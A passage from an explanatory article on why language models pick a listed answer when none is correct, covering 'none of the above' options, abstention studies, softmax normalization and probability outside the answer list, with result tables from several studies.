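People make similar mistakes. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 30 sums, three of which had no correct option, with a text box for the answer. On the 27 ordinary sums, the volunteers averaged 26.5 correct. Given 6 + 8 with the options 15 and 16, some wrote "B" and others wrote 14 or "None". The published figures conflict on how many noticed the problem. According to the study, the average volunteer spotted 2.02 of the three faulty questions, 14 people spotted none and 15 missed only one. Even if the remaining 21 had spotted all three,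 the average would have been only 1.86. The study shows that some people pick a wrong option when no correct one is listed, but it doesn't give a reliable rate to compare with the models'.

The researchers also suspect that people pass this habit on to models through the preference data used in alignment. They checked 50 mathematical examples from a public preference dataset and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were incorrect. To show that these errors cause models to accept wrong options, someone would have to train models on corrected data and compare them with models trained on the original data.

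### The least incorrect option

If GPT-4o can add 59 and 63, ignorance doesn't explain why it picks 117 or 123. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that a model may choose whichever option looks best without treating the others as wrong. This looks the same as knowing the answer unless the correct option is missing or someone asks about the wrong options separately.

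To test the idea, the researchers first removed questions that a model might have answered correctly by luck. They took knowledge questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and presented each question's options in every possible order. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly every time. A model that answers this consistently should also be able to identify the other options as wrong.

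They then asked about each option as a separate true/false question. In another test, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above". The table gives the results in percent for MMLU, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Accepts the correct answer as true | Rejects a wrong answer as false | Chooses "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 42 | 23 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 91 | 59 | 25 |
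| ChatGPT-3.5 | 88 | 69 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 73 | 60 |

Llama 3 70B called 58% of the wrong answers true on questions it had answered correctly in every ordering of the options. GPT-4o called 27% of them true. It chose "none of the above" only 60% of the time, though it had answered all of these questions correctly before the change. Worked examples raised this to 69%, but with them Llama 2 13B fell to 7% on MMLU and to zero on the medical questions.

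A model might avoid the phrase "none of the above" regardless of whether the other options are correct, so the researchers also tested a different response. They replaced the correct option with a meaningless string and told the models that they could respond "no answer" if no option was correct. GPT-4o did so on about 60% of the questions in both sets and chose one of the options on the rest. GPT-4o mini responded "no answer" on about 33%. The open models, including Llama 3 70B, had trouble following the instruction, so the researchers reported no figures for them.

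Wang and colleagues next gave the models the questions they had answered wrongly and asked them to select every correct option. The selections included the correct option 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. The models had apparently treated the correct answer as plausible but ranked another one higher. When the researchers replaced that higher-ranked wrong answer with a meaningless string, the models switched to the correct answer on 31% to 58% of the questions. The lower figure is close to chance, since a random guess among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time.

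They also looked at the probability of "yes" in the true/false questions. For each model's most convincing wrong option, it was 84% to 99% as high as for the correct one. But the average for wrong options included only those that the model had mistakenly accepted, so the comparison shows that a model is about as confident in its false "yes" answers as in its true ones. It doesn't show that wrong options usually score almost as high as correct ones.

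The hypothesis fits all of these results, but they have other possible causes. A model that tends to say "yes" would also accept many wrong answers. A model that has rarely seen exam questions without a correct option would be unlikely to write "no answer", even if it judged each option well. Wang and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to choose the best option without teaching them that the others are wrong.

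Some evidence about the inner workings of models also suggests that they compare the options. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* examines the rival idea that a model scores each option for correctness as soon as it has read it. If so, the model could reject a whole list just because every score was low. But some questions can't be answered this way. When asked which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model can't score the first option before it has read the second. It also can't score options as it reads them if they come before the question, since it reads from left to right. Llama 3.1 70B nevertheless answered 92% of a set of easy science questions correctly with the options first, against 99% with the question first.

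The study then identified the attention heads that contributed most directly to the correct answer. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Nearly the same heads contributed most whether the question or the options came first. Since early marks are impossible when the options come first, they are unlikely to be the main method when the question comes first. They could still play a supporting part, and the experiments covered only Llama 3 models. The experiments also do not rule out that the model judges each option after reading the whole prompt.

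All the chat models in the tests by Góral's and Wang's groups date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the chat models of late 2026. The improvement from step-by-step reasoning gives some reason to expect that models that reason before answering more often reject lists with no correct answer. The 2026 results in this section come from decision models and video models, and they show that the problem persists in systems that answer directly. The closest match to the older work is Zhong, Li and Lai's arithmetic test, in which Jev, much like GPT-4o in 2024, was good at finding a right result on the list but bad at rejecting lists that had none.

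### A hidden "uncertain" between true and false?

If a statement is either true or false, a true/false question about it always lists the correct option. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, argues that even then, Jev's probabilities behave as if an option were missing.

Porcedda wrote 92 problems for which the exact probability of a statement is known, and expressed them in 365 forms. For example, if 800 of 1,000 objects are called "zors", the statement that a randomly sampled object is a zor has probability 0.8. Jev answered each item through its three question types. The Noul returned a probability directly, and the Choice offered "True" and "False". The Score used ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". Porcedda numbered these levels in equal steps from 0 to 1 and averaged them, weighting each by the probability Jev gave it.

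The three should agree, but they didn't. On average, the Noul missed the exact probability by 0.08, the Score by 0.11 and the Choice by 0.24. The Choice gave probabilities of "True" that were much too high for statements that had at least an even chance of being true.

To account for this, Porcedda supposes that Jev divides its probability among three values, with shares T for true, U for uncertain and F for false. The Choice has no place for the uncertain share, so it drops U and rescales the other two:

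P(True) = T / (T + F) = T / (1 − U)

This is the same operation that turned Sydney's 0.06 into 0.6. Nobody can observe the three shares, so Porcedda had to estimate them. He set T equal to the Score average, because that was close to the exact probability, and assumed that U follows a curve:

U = T^α × (1 − T)^β

The best fit to Jev's answers was α = 0.530 and β = 1.011. When T is 0.4, the curve gives a U of 0.367, so F is 1 − 0.4 − 0.367 = 0.233. The predicted Choice probability is then T / (T + F) = 0.4 / 0.633 = 0.632. The table shows the same calculation for three more values of T.

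| True (T) | Uncertain (U) | False (F) | Predicted Choice probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The predictions account for about 83% of the variation in Jev's Choice probabilities. This is a good fit for a curve with two adjustable numbers, but weak evidence for a third value inside Jev. Whenever the Choice probability is higher than T, setting U to 1 − (T / Choice probability) makes the formula match exactly. For example, if T is 0.5 and the Choice probability is 0.76, U has to be 0.34. A bias towards the word "True" would produce the same numbers without any hidden uncertainty.

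The curve also takes the whole uncertain share from the "false" side. At an even chance, it leaves 0.5 for true and only 0.16 for false. If uncertainty took equally from both, the Choice would return 0.5, the correct answer. Position might also contribute. Porcedda's sample item lists "False" before "True", and Munot found that position affects Jev's choice among identical options. Jev picked the last copy most often on ECtHR, but it picked the first more often than the last on MetaTool and HotpotQA, so the direction of any such effect on "True" and "False" is unknown. Porcedda uses the third value to describe how the answers behave and accepts that the results do not prove that Jev contains one.

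The correction can be useful even if the explanation is wrong. Inverting the curve converts each Choice probability into an estimate of T, and this cut the average error from 0.24 to 0.12 on the dataset Porcedda used to fit the curve. New kinds of questions might need a different curve.

Porcedda also shows how interpreting the same output differently can change a decision. Suppose that a wrong action costs 100 and passing the case to a person costs 45. Jev returns 0.632 for "True". If the program takes this at face value, acting on "True" has the lowest expected cost, at 36.8. After the correction to 0.4, acting on "False" has the lowest, at 40. If the program keeps the uncertain share separate, the probability of truth could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.767. The expected cost could then be as high as 60 for acting on "True" and 76.7 for acting on "False", so a cautious program would pass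 the case to a person at a cost of 45.

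## Does a "none of the above" option repair the list?

Porcedda's cautious program kept a separate share for "uncertain". A caller can add a similar share to a list of answers by including "none of the above" or, as OpenAI suggests, "other". The list then covers every case, but the added option only helps if the model gives it a sensible probability.

### What the extra entry changes

Let the new entry have a logit z₀, the null logit. Softmax then has one more term in its divisor:

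pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

With "none of the above" added, the probabilities of all n + 1 options still sum to one, so the highest is at least 1/(n + 1). But "none of the above" can now have the highest probability. If its logit, z₀, is far above the others, every substantive answer has a probability close to zero.

The "none of the above" option also supplies the factor that a Choice leaves out, because 1 − p₀ is the model's probability that the list contains the correct answer. Suppose a model gives this option the exact probability it assigns to all answers outside the list. In the first state of the Australian example, it returns 0.06 for Sydney, 0.03 for Melbourne, 0.01 for Perth and 0.90 for "none of the above". In the second, it returns 0.54, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.10 for the same options. A program that previously received 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in both states can now act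 on Sydney in the second and refrain from acting in the first.

Adding "none of the above" lets the probabilities of the other answers total anything from zero to one. The total still cannot exceed one, so the option does not help when several answers are correct.

### The outside option in economics

Economists who model consumer choice have a similar problem. Sales figures show how buyers divide among products, but not how attractive the products are compared with buying nothing. The standard remedy is an "outside option", which stands for buying none of the products and has a logit of zero. Any other fixed number would do, since only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Every other logit then measures how a product compares with not buying:

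zᵢ = ln(pᵢ / p₀)

Suppose that 30 of 100 households buy car A in one year, 10 buy car B and 60 buy neither. The next year 15 buy A, 5 buy B and 80 buy neither. Car A has 75% of sales in both years, so a softmax over the two cars would show no change. If "neither" is added as an option with a logit of 0, A's logit falls from ln(30/60), or −0.69, to ln(15/80), or −1.67, and B's falls by the same 0.98. To measure this fall, an economist needs to know how many households could have bought a car, including those that didn't.

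In the earlier example, softmax gave the same option probabilities for logits of 2, 1 and −1 as for −8, −9 and −11. Adding a "none of the above" option with a logit of zero separates the two lists, because that option gets a probability of 0.09 on the first and more than 0.999 on the second.

This works only if the model learned its other logits relative to that zero. If every training list contains a correct answer, the null option is never right, and raising all the other logits together always reduces the training loss. A model trained this way would learn to put them far above zero and almost never reject a list. The training data must therefore include lists with no correct answer.

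### Why the length of the list matters

A fixed null logit also makes the probability of rejection depend on the length of the list. Suppose the null logit is 2 and every listed option is wrong, with a logit of 0. The null option then has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and each wrong option has a weight of 1. With three wrong options, the null option's probability is 7.39 / 10.39, or 0.71. With 20 it is 7.39 / 27.39, or 0.27, and with 77 it is 0.09. The options are equally wrong on all three lists, but a program that requires a rejection probability of at least 0.5 would reject only the shortest list.

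Rejection still ranks first in this example because every wrong option scores well below it. Real scores vary, so a longer list is more likely to include a wrong option with an unusually high score. If the wrong options' logits are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at least one exceeds 2 in 7% of lists of three and 37% of lists of 20.

A developer could make the null option's weight grow in proportion to the number of options. Rejection would then get a probability of 0.71 for any number of wrong options with logits of 0. But this would lower the probability of a correct answer on a long list. If a correct answer with a logit of 4 replaced one of the 20 wrong options, it would get 0.67 with the fixed null logit but only 0.44 with the growing weight, barely ahead of rejection at 0.40.

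Under probability theory, if only one answer can be correct, the null option's weight should instead equal the combined weight of all unlisted answers. Adding an answer to the list then subtracts its weight from the null option and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. In the first Australian state, everything outside the list had a weight of 90. Suppose Canberra accounts for 85 of that. When the caller adds Canberra, the null weight should fall to 5, which gives Canberra 0.85 and "none of the above" 0.05. If the null weight stays at 90, Canberra gets 0.46 and "none of the above" gets 0.49, so "none of the above" has the highest probability even though the list contains the right answer.

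A language model that reads the whole list first can give "none of the above" a different logit for each list. It can avoid these errors, but only by working out whether the right answer is missing.

### An answer with no content of its own

A model can judge "Sydney" using what it has learned about Australia, but whether "none of the above" is true also depends on all the other entries. For example, replacing Perth with Canberra makes it false. If an evaluator scores the full text of each answer without showing the model the list, the phrase doesn't refer to anything, and its likelihood mostly reflects how common it is.

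A model can establish that "none of the above" is correct either by working out the answer and finding that it isn't listed, or by ruling out the listed answers one by one. Ruling them all out gets harder as the list grows. If a model correctly rejects each wrong answer 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it rejects all of them 86% of the time when there are three, but only 36% of the time when there are 20.

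Philosophers of science have a name for an entry like this. In his essay *Scientific Inference* (1970), Abner Shimony called the claim that all the stated theories are false the "catch-all hypothesis". It causes trouble in Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a theory H₁ after some evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) P(E | H₁) / (P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) P(E | Hₙ) + P(C) P(E | C))

The formula has the same form as softmax with a null option. Each theory's weight is its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The likelihood of C, the catch-all, is the difficult term.

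In 1859, for example, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. An undiscovered planet or a belt of small bodies near the Sun might have explained this. Physicists now explain it with Einstein's general relativity, which belonged to the catch-all until Einstein developed it in 1915. Scoring the catch-all in 1859 would have required the probability of Mercury's motion given "some theory that nobody has thought of". That probability is an average over unknown theories with unknown weights, so it has no definite value.

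Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that estimating this likelihood would require predicting the future course of science, so he proposed comparing only the stated theories with each other. Dividing one theory's probability by another's cancels the divisor they share, including the catch-all's term, as it does with softmax probabilities. Like an option probability, the resulting ratio could have ranked the planet against the belt of small bodies but could not have shown that both were wrong. A ranking may still be enough for a scientist deciding which of two theories to test next.

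A model that answers exam questions is often in a better position than an astronomer in 1859. If it has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can check whether Canberra is listed instead of averaging over unknown answers. Rejecting every option should therefore be easiest when the model can produce the answer itself, or when the options are obviously irrelevant.

### Irrelevant options and plausible ones

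Munot tested the second condition by adding "none of the above" to lists with no correct answer. The table shows how often each decision model chose that option.

| Options on the list | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, supplied wrong passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| ECtHR, cases with no violation | 37% | 7% | 17% |

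A "none of the above" option works very well when the list contains random entries and fairly well when it contains the wrong passages supplied with a question. Both results are a large improvement on the same kinds of list without the option, where the models could only choose a wrong entry or, in one case, refuse. The option mostly fails on the court cases, where Liquid d1 still named a violated article in 93% of the cases in which the court had found no violation.

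One possible reason is that people bring such cases because they believe the state violated a particular article. The facts may therefore point strongly to that article, even if the court found no violation. To choose "none of the above", a model has to assess the complaint's merits as well as its subject. Munot did not test this explanation.

Some models are much better than others at choosing a rejection option when the input is irrelevant. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to sort messages to a bank into 77 categories or "other", and mixed in 500 lines of everyday conversation unrelated to banking. Two Gemini models labelled 96% of these lines "other", and GPT-4o mini labelled 85% that way. Three open models did so for only 6% to 36%. The commercial models' results show that a rejection option can be chosen despite 77 competing categories,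 which would outweigh the fixed null logit described above.

Vision-language models show a similar contrast. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) removed the correct answer from questions about pictures and offered "none of the above". Both models tested chose that option almost every time when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, but their performance fell sharply on harder lists.

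### When "none of the above" replaces the right answer

Exam questions are a harder test because their wrong options are meant to be tempting. In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on ordinary lists with lettered options, but replacing an option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. The models were also well calibrated on true/false questions, so they did not have trouble judging answers in general.

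Tam and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 28 models and questions from MMLU. They used three versions of each question: the original, one with "none of the above" in place of the right answer, and one with it in place of a wrong answer. The models reasoned step by step before answering. An earlier version of the study lists every model's accuracy, and some of those results follow, in percent.

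| Model | Original question | "None of the above" is correct | "None of the above" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 66 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93 | 59 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89 | 49 | 83 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80 | 21 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 32 | 72 |
| Average of 28 models | 74 | 35 | 67 |

The study describes the drop as a consistent 30% to 50%, but in its own figures DeepSeek-V3 lost 25 percentage points and Claude 3 Haiku lost 60. Strong models usually did better than weak ones, though even the best answered a third of the changed questions incorrectly.

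The drop also varied by subject. It was 14.6% in college mathematics and 20.1% in high school mathematics, but 46.8% in marketing and 48.1% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematical question and find that it isn't listed, whereas in business ethics it has to compare the options with each other. This explanation fits the two routes to rejection described above, but it doesn't fit all of the data. The drop in elementary mathematics was 31.1%, larger than the 26.3% in high school US history. Scores also have less room to fall in subjects where a model already does badly.

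Callers who relied on the models' confidence would have seen almost no sign of the extra errors when "none of the above" was correct. The average probability that GPT-4o mini gave to its chosen letter fell by only 0.03, while its accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points. The two measurements are not quite comparable, since the model answered immediately in the confidence test and reasoned first in the accuracy test.

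People find these questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 study by David DiBattista and others, in which students' average score fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when "none of the above" was the right answer. The drop for the 28 models was about half. Tam and colleagues also compare this to eyewitnesses, who tend to identify someone in a police line-up even when they should identify nobody.

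### What does a drop in accuracy show?

One possible explanation is that the models fail to reject wrong answers, and some examples support it. Tam and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of four substances are steroid-based: testosterone, triglycerides, progesterone and DNA. GPT-4o chose the correct pair, testosterone and progesterone, when it was listed. When "none of the above" replaced that pair, GPT-4o chose an option that added DNA, even though it correctly answered "no" when asked separately whether DNA is steroid-based.

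Models may also avoid the phrase itself. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, point out that exam writers often include such an option but seldom make it the right answer, so a model could learn from its training text that the phrase is usually wrong. They replaced the right answers in 13,346 MMLU questions with "None of the other answers", and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the result. The model must have been drawn away from the phrase or towards the wrong answers.

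The wording of the option also affects accuracy. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases with three models. Llama 3 8B chose the right answer 13% of the time when the option was worded "Answer not found" and 32% when it was worded "None of the above". GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 38% to 49% across the phrases. No phrase brought any model above 50%, so a better phrase would recover only part of the loss.

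Training can reduce the avoidance. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions in all three versions, using pairs of correct and incorrect responses. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. But the model also chose the option more often when it was wrong, and accuracy on those questions fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions outside its training data, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 38.9% when the option was correct and fell from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was wrong.

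Sánchez Salido and colleagues prefer another explanation, that models rely on memorized questions and answers. A model that has seen an MMLU question before can recognize its answer, but not when that answer has been removed from the options. They compared MMLU with a private set of university entrance questions that had never appeared online. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set. This suggests that memorization contributes, but most of the loss remains on questions the models are unlikely to have seen.

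A model might instead have reached its original answers by elimination. A student who doesn't know Australia's capital can pick Canberra after ruling out Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. That student would also get the changed question right, because the same three cities are still wrong. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* replaced answers to test whether models can rule out options that contradict known facts. The large drops therefore count against strict elimination as the models' usual method and fit better with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that models pick the least incorrect option.

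Some of the drop is also the fault of the questions. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question about the name for an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus". With that removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice, since it names the previous stage. They used GPT-4o to filter out such questions, but on a sample of 200 its labels matched human ones only 72.4% of the time. (They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the same sample. Kappa corrects agreement for chance and can't normally be higher than the raw agreement, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.)

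In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answers to 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the questions and found that the new option was correct for only 68 of them. If other benchmarks have a similar share of unsuitable questions, studies without such a check overstate how often models fail to reject the listed answers.

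### Models that reason before answering

The drop remained on the 68 checked questions. All six models that Bedi and colleagues tested became less accurate, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. The two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, went from 55 to 29. With so few questions the exact figures are uncertain, but Sánchez Salido and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU:

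| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy after replacement | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning) | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 62% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than DeepSeek-R1-70B on the original questions but far worse on the changed ones, so a model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor predictor of how well it will use the "none of the above" option.

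Newer models do better on mathematics, but they still make mistakes. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from questions with ten options. The instructions told models to respond "ABSTAIN" if no listed option was valid, and set a score of minus one for a wrong choice and zero for abstaining. To exclude questions that a model couldn't solve, Kim and Jung looked separately at those it had answered correctly in all of several runs with the right answer listed. The table shows how often models still chose a wrong option on these questions. For the last column, the instructions gave the scoring rule but did not mention that every option might be wrong.

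| Model | Wrong choices, full instructions | Wrong choices, scoring rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5 | 10.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.5% | 75.7% |

The models probably did not make these errors out of ignorance, because they had repeatedly found the right answers. The response "ABSTAIN" also avoids the exam phrase "none of the above", which models may have learned to avoid. The errors are therefore mostly failures to reject the listed options, apart from any faulty questions that the researchers' filter missed. Mentioning that every option might be wrong helped every model tested with and without this warning. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the results by at most 1.5 percentage points.

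The error rate was higher outside mathematics. In a set of 340 questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had reliably solved. Kim and Jung caution against a direct comparison because these questions had fewer options and came from a different benchmark, but the result matches the subject differences that Tam's group found.

Rejecting every option is harder still when the model doesn't know the answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions about findings from Arctic research and included "I abstain from answering" as an option on each. They tested eight recent models at high reasoning effort, with and without the right answer listed. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average.

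| Model | Abstains when the answer is listed | Abstains when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable after correction for multiple tests. Astra abstained on 74.1% of the lists without the answer, but also on 63.0% of the lists that contained it, so its abstentions are weak evidence that the answer was missing. The researchers relied on automated checks for their questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some answers marked correct may be wrong.

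Depending on its wording, the extra option can mean that every listed answer is wrong, that the model doesn't know the answer, or both. "None of the above" is false whenever the right answer is listed, but a model that doesn't know the answer can reasonably abstain whether or not it is listed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) combined the two meanings in a single choice. It warned models that some questions might have no correct answer, told them to choose "5" if they didn't see a clearly correct one, and then modelled the use of "5" as a function of their confidence. If a model uses an option mainly when it is unsure, the caller can't tell whether the list lacks the answer or the model doesn't know it.

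Reasoning may also be less helpful when the question itself is flawed. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models were generally worse at abstaining and produced long chains of reasoning when they should have stopped. Reasoning may have helped on the exams because checking a calculated result against a list is a different task.

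### The cost when the right answer is listed

A rejection option can also lead a model to reject a list that contains the right answer. When *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* added "none of the above" to four options that included the right one, the accuracy of InternVL 2.5 8B, a small image model, fell from 61.4% to 55.7% on a set of bird photographs. In the experiment by Tam and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.4% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option.

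Whether the option is worth this loss of accuracy depends on how often the right answer is missing. Without the option, the average model in Tam's experiment would be correct on 73.8% of the lists that contain the answer and on none of the others. With it, the model would be correct on 67.4% of the lists that contain the answer and 35.0% of those that don't. The option therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of lists lack the answer. For DeepSeek-V3, which rejected such lists more reliably, the threshold is about 8%.

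These figures weight all errors equally. If rejecting a list only sends it to a person, while acting on a wrong answer costs a lot of money, a "none of the above" option can be worthwhile even when few lists lack a correct answer. The caller would still have to measure both kinds of error on its own lists, because rejection rates vary so much from one type of list to another.

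## Do the scores before normalization hold the missing information?

A "none of the above" option helps only if the model will choose it. An evaluator who can see the raw scores could instead look at what normalization discards. In the first state in the Australian example, the model's softmax removes the common level of the logits. The evaluator then discards the 0.90 probability on tokens outside the list and rescales the rest, which gives Sydney 0.6.

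The 0.90 and the level of the logits might each indicate that the correct answer is missing, but for different reasons. The 0.90 is the probability that the model writes something other than one of the options, while the level of the logits is a by-product of training with no agreed meaning.

### What the remaining 0.90 can mean

If most of the 0.90 falls on "Canberra" or "None", the model is rejecting the list. But it could also fall on "The", as the start of "The answer is A", or on an asterisk that would put the letter in bold. The model would then be choosing from the list in a form the evaluator doesn't count.

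The remainder, meaning the probability outside the option letters, can reveal a rejection only if the model would give one. Góral and colleagues gave models sums in which both answer options were wrong. After a warning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly all of them, so it probably put a lot of probability outside the two letters. GPT-4o rejected almost none, so its remainder was probably small.

When the evaluator scores the full text of each answer, different wordings of the same answer add to the remainder. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't listed. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so the option "puddle" can score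 higher. Similarly, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scored "Canada" higher when the researchers changed "USA" to "U.S. of A."

They corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 with the question and 0.000001 without it, while "puddle" has 0.0002 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is more probable, but the question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely and "puddle" only twice as likely. Choosing by this ratio raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It lowered accuracy on some other sets, for example from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier questions in ARC, a collection of school science tests.

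These ratios don't have to sum to one, so they could all be low. But a wrong answer won't reliably have a low ratio, because a question about Australia's capital would also make "Sydney" more probable. Holtzman and colleagues used the ratios only to rank the answers on a list. They also found that models often give high probability to generic answers such as "I don't know". This interferes with ranking, but that part of the remainder might help a caller detect a missing answer.

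### Almost everything outside the list, or almost nothing

Nobody can measure surface form competition exactly, because that would require listing every wording of an answer. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Sarah Wiegreffe and her colleagues set an upper limit on it. Other wordings of the listed answers can have at most the remaining probability, which is one minus the answer mass, so they can't change the winner if this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. Adding all of it to "puddle" gives 0.45, which is still less than 0.55. In the first Australian state, the gap between Sydney and Melbourne is 0.03 and the remainder is 0.90, so other wordings could change the winner.

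The same study measured what makes the answer mass large by giving models MMLU items with and without the question, and with and without the list of answers. With neither, the answer mass averaged about 0%. The list alone raised it to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only another 3 percentage points, though it raised accuracy by 12.

The models put two thirds of their probability on the list even when there was no question, and so no right answer. The answer mass in this experiment was therefore mostly a measure of whether a model had seen the list, and a poor measure of whether the list suited the question. Both hiding and showing the list cause problems for an evaluator. If the prompt hides the list, nearly all the probability falls outside it, even when it contains the right answer. If the prompt shows the list with lettered options and one worked example, the answer mass is close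 to 100% for all six models in the study.

A larger answer mass didn't reliably go with better answers either. Across prompts, the rank correlation between average answer mass and MMLU accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, and −0.84 for OPT 30B, which was trained only to predict text. These comparisons are between prompts, so they don't show whether a low answer mass on one question is a warning.

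Newer models trained to follow instructions usually put little probability on tokens outside the list of options, as the AnyJev tests showed. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) measured this leftover probability in a different setting, and a later version covers ten open models current in late 2025. Each prompt described a chance event or a choice and stopped just before the outcome, as in "The die lands on face number". The table shows the average probability of tokens other than the expected outcomes for five of the models.

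| Model | Dice | Coins | Choice between letters | Choice between two named options | Diagnosis from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.052 | 0.106 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Phi-4 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.235 | 0.036 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.113 | 0.249 |

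The expected outcomes cover everything that each scenario allows, so none of the remaining probability indicates a missing answer. Mistral Small's remainder of 0.249 came from its tendency to put the diagnosis in bold type, which starts with asterisks. A program that rejected lists with a remainder above 0.2 would often have rejected Mistral's diagnoses for their formatting. Gemma's remainder in the same scenario was zero to three decimal places. A threshold would have to suit the model and the prompt.

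An evaluator with an open model can avoid part of this problem by checking which tokens make up the remainder. "Canberra", "None" and "Neither" count towards rejection, while "**", "The" and "Sydney" don't. The evaluator has to judge what each token means, and some first tokens are ambiguous. For example, "The" could also begin "The correct answer is not listed".

### A level that training leaves open

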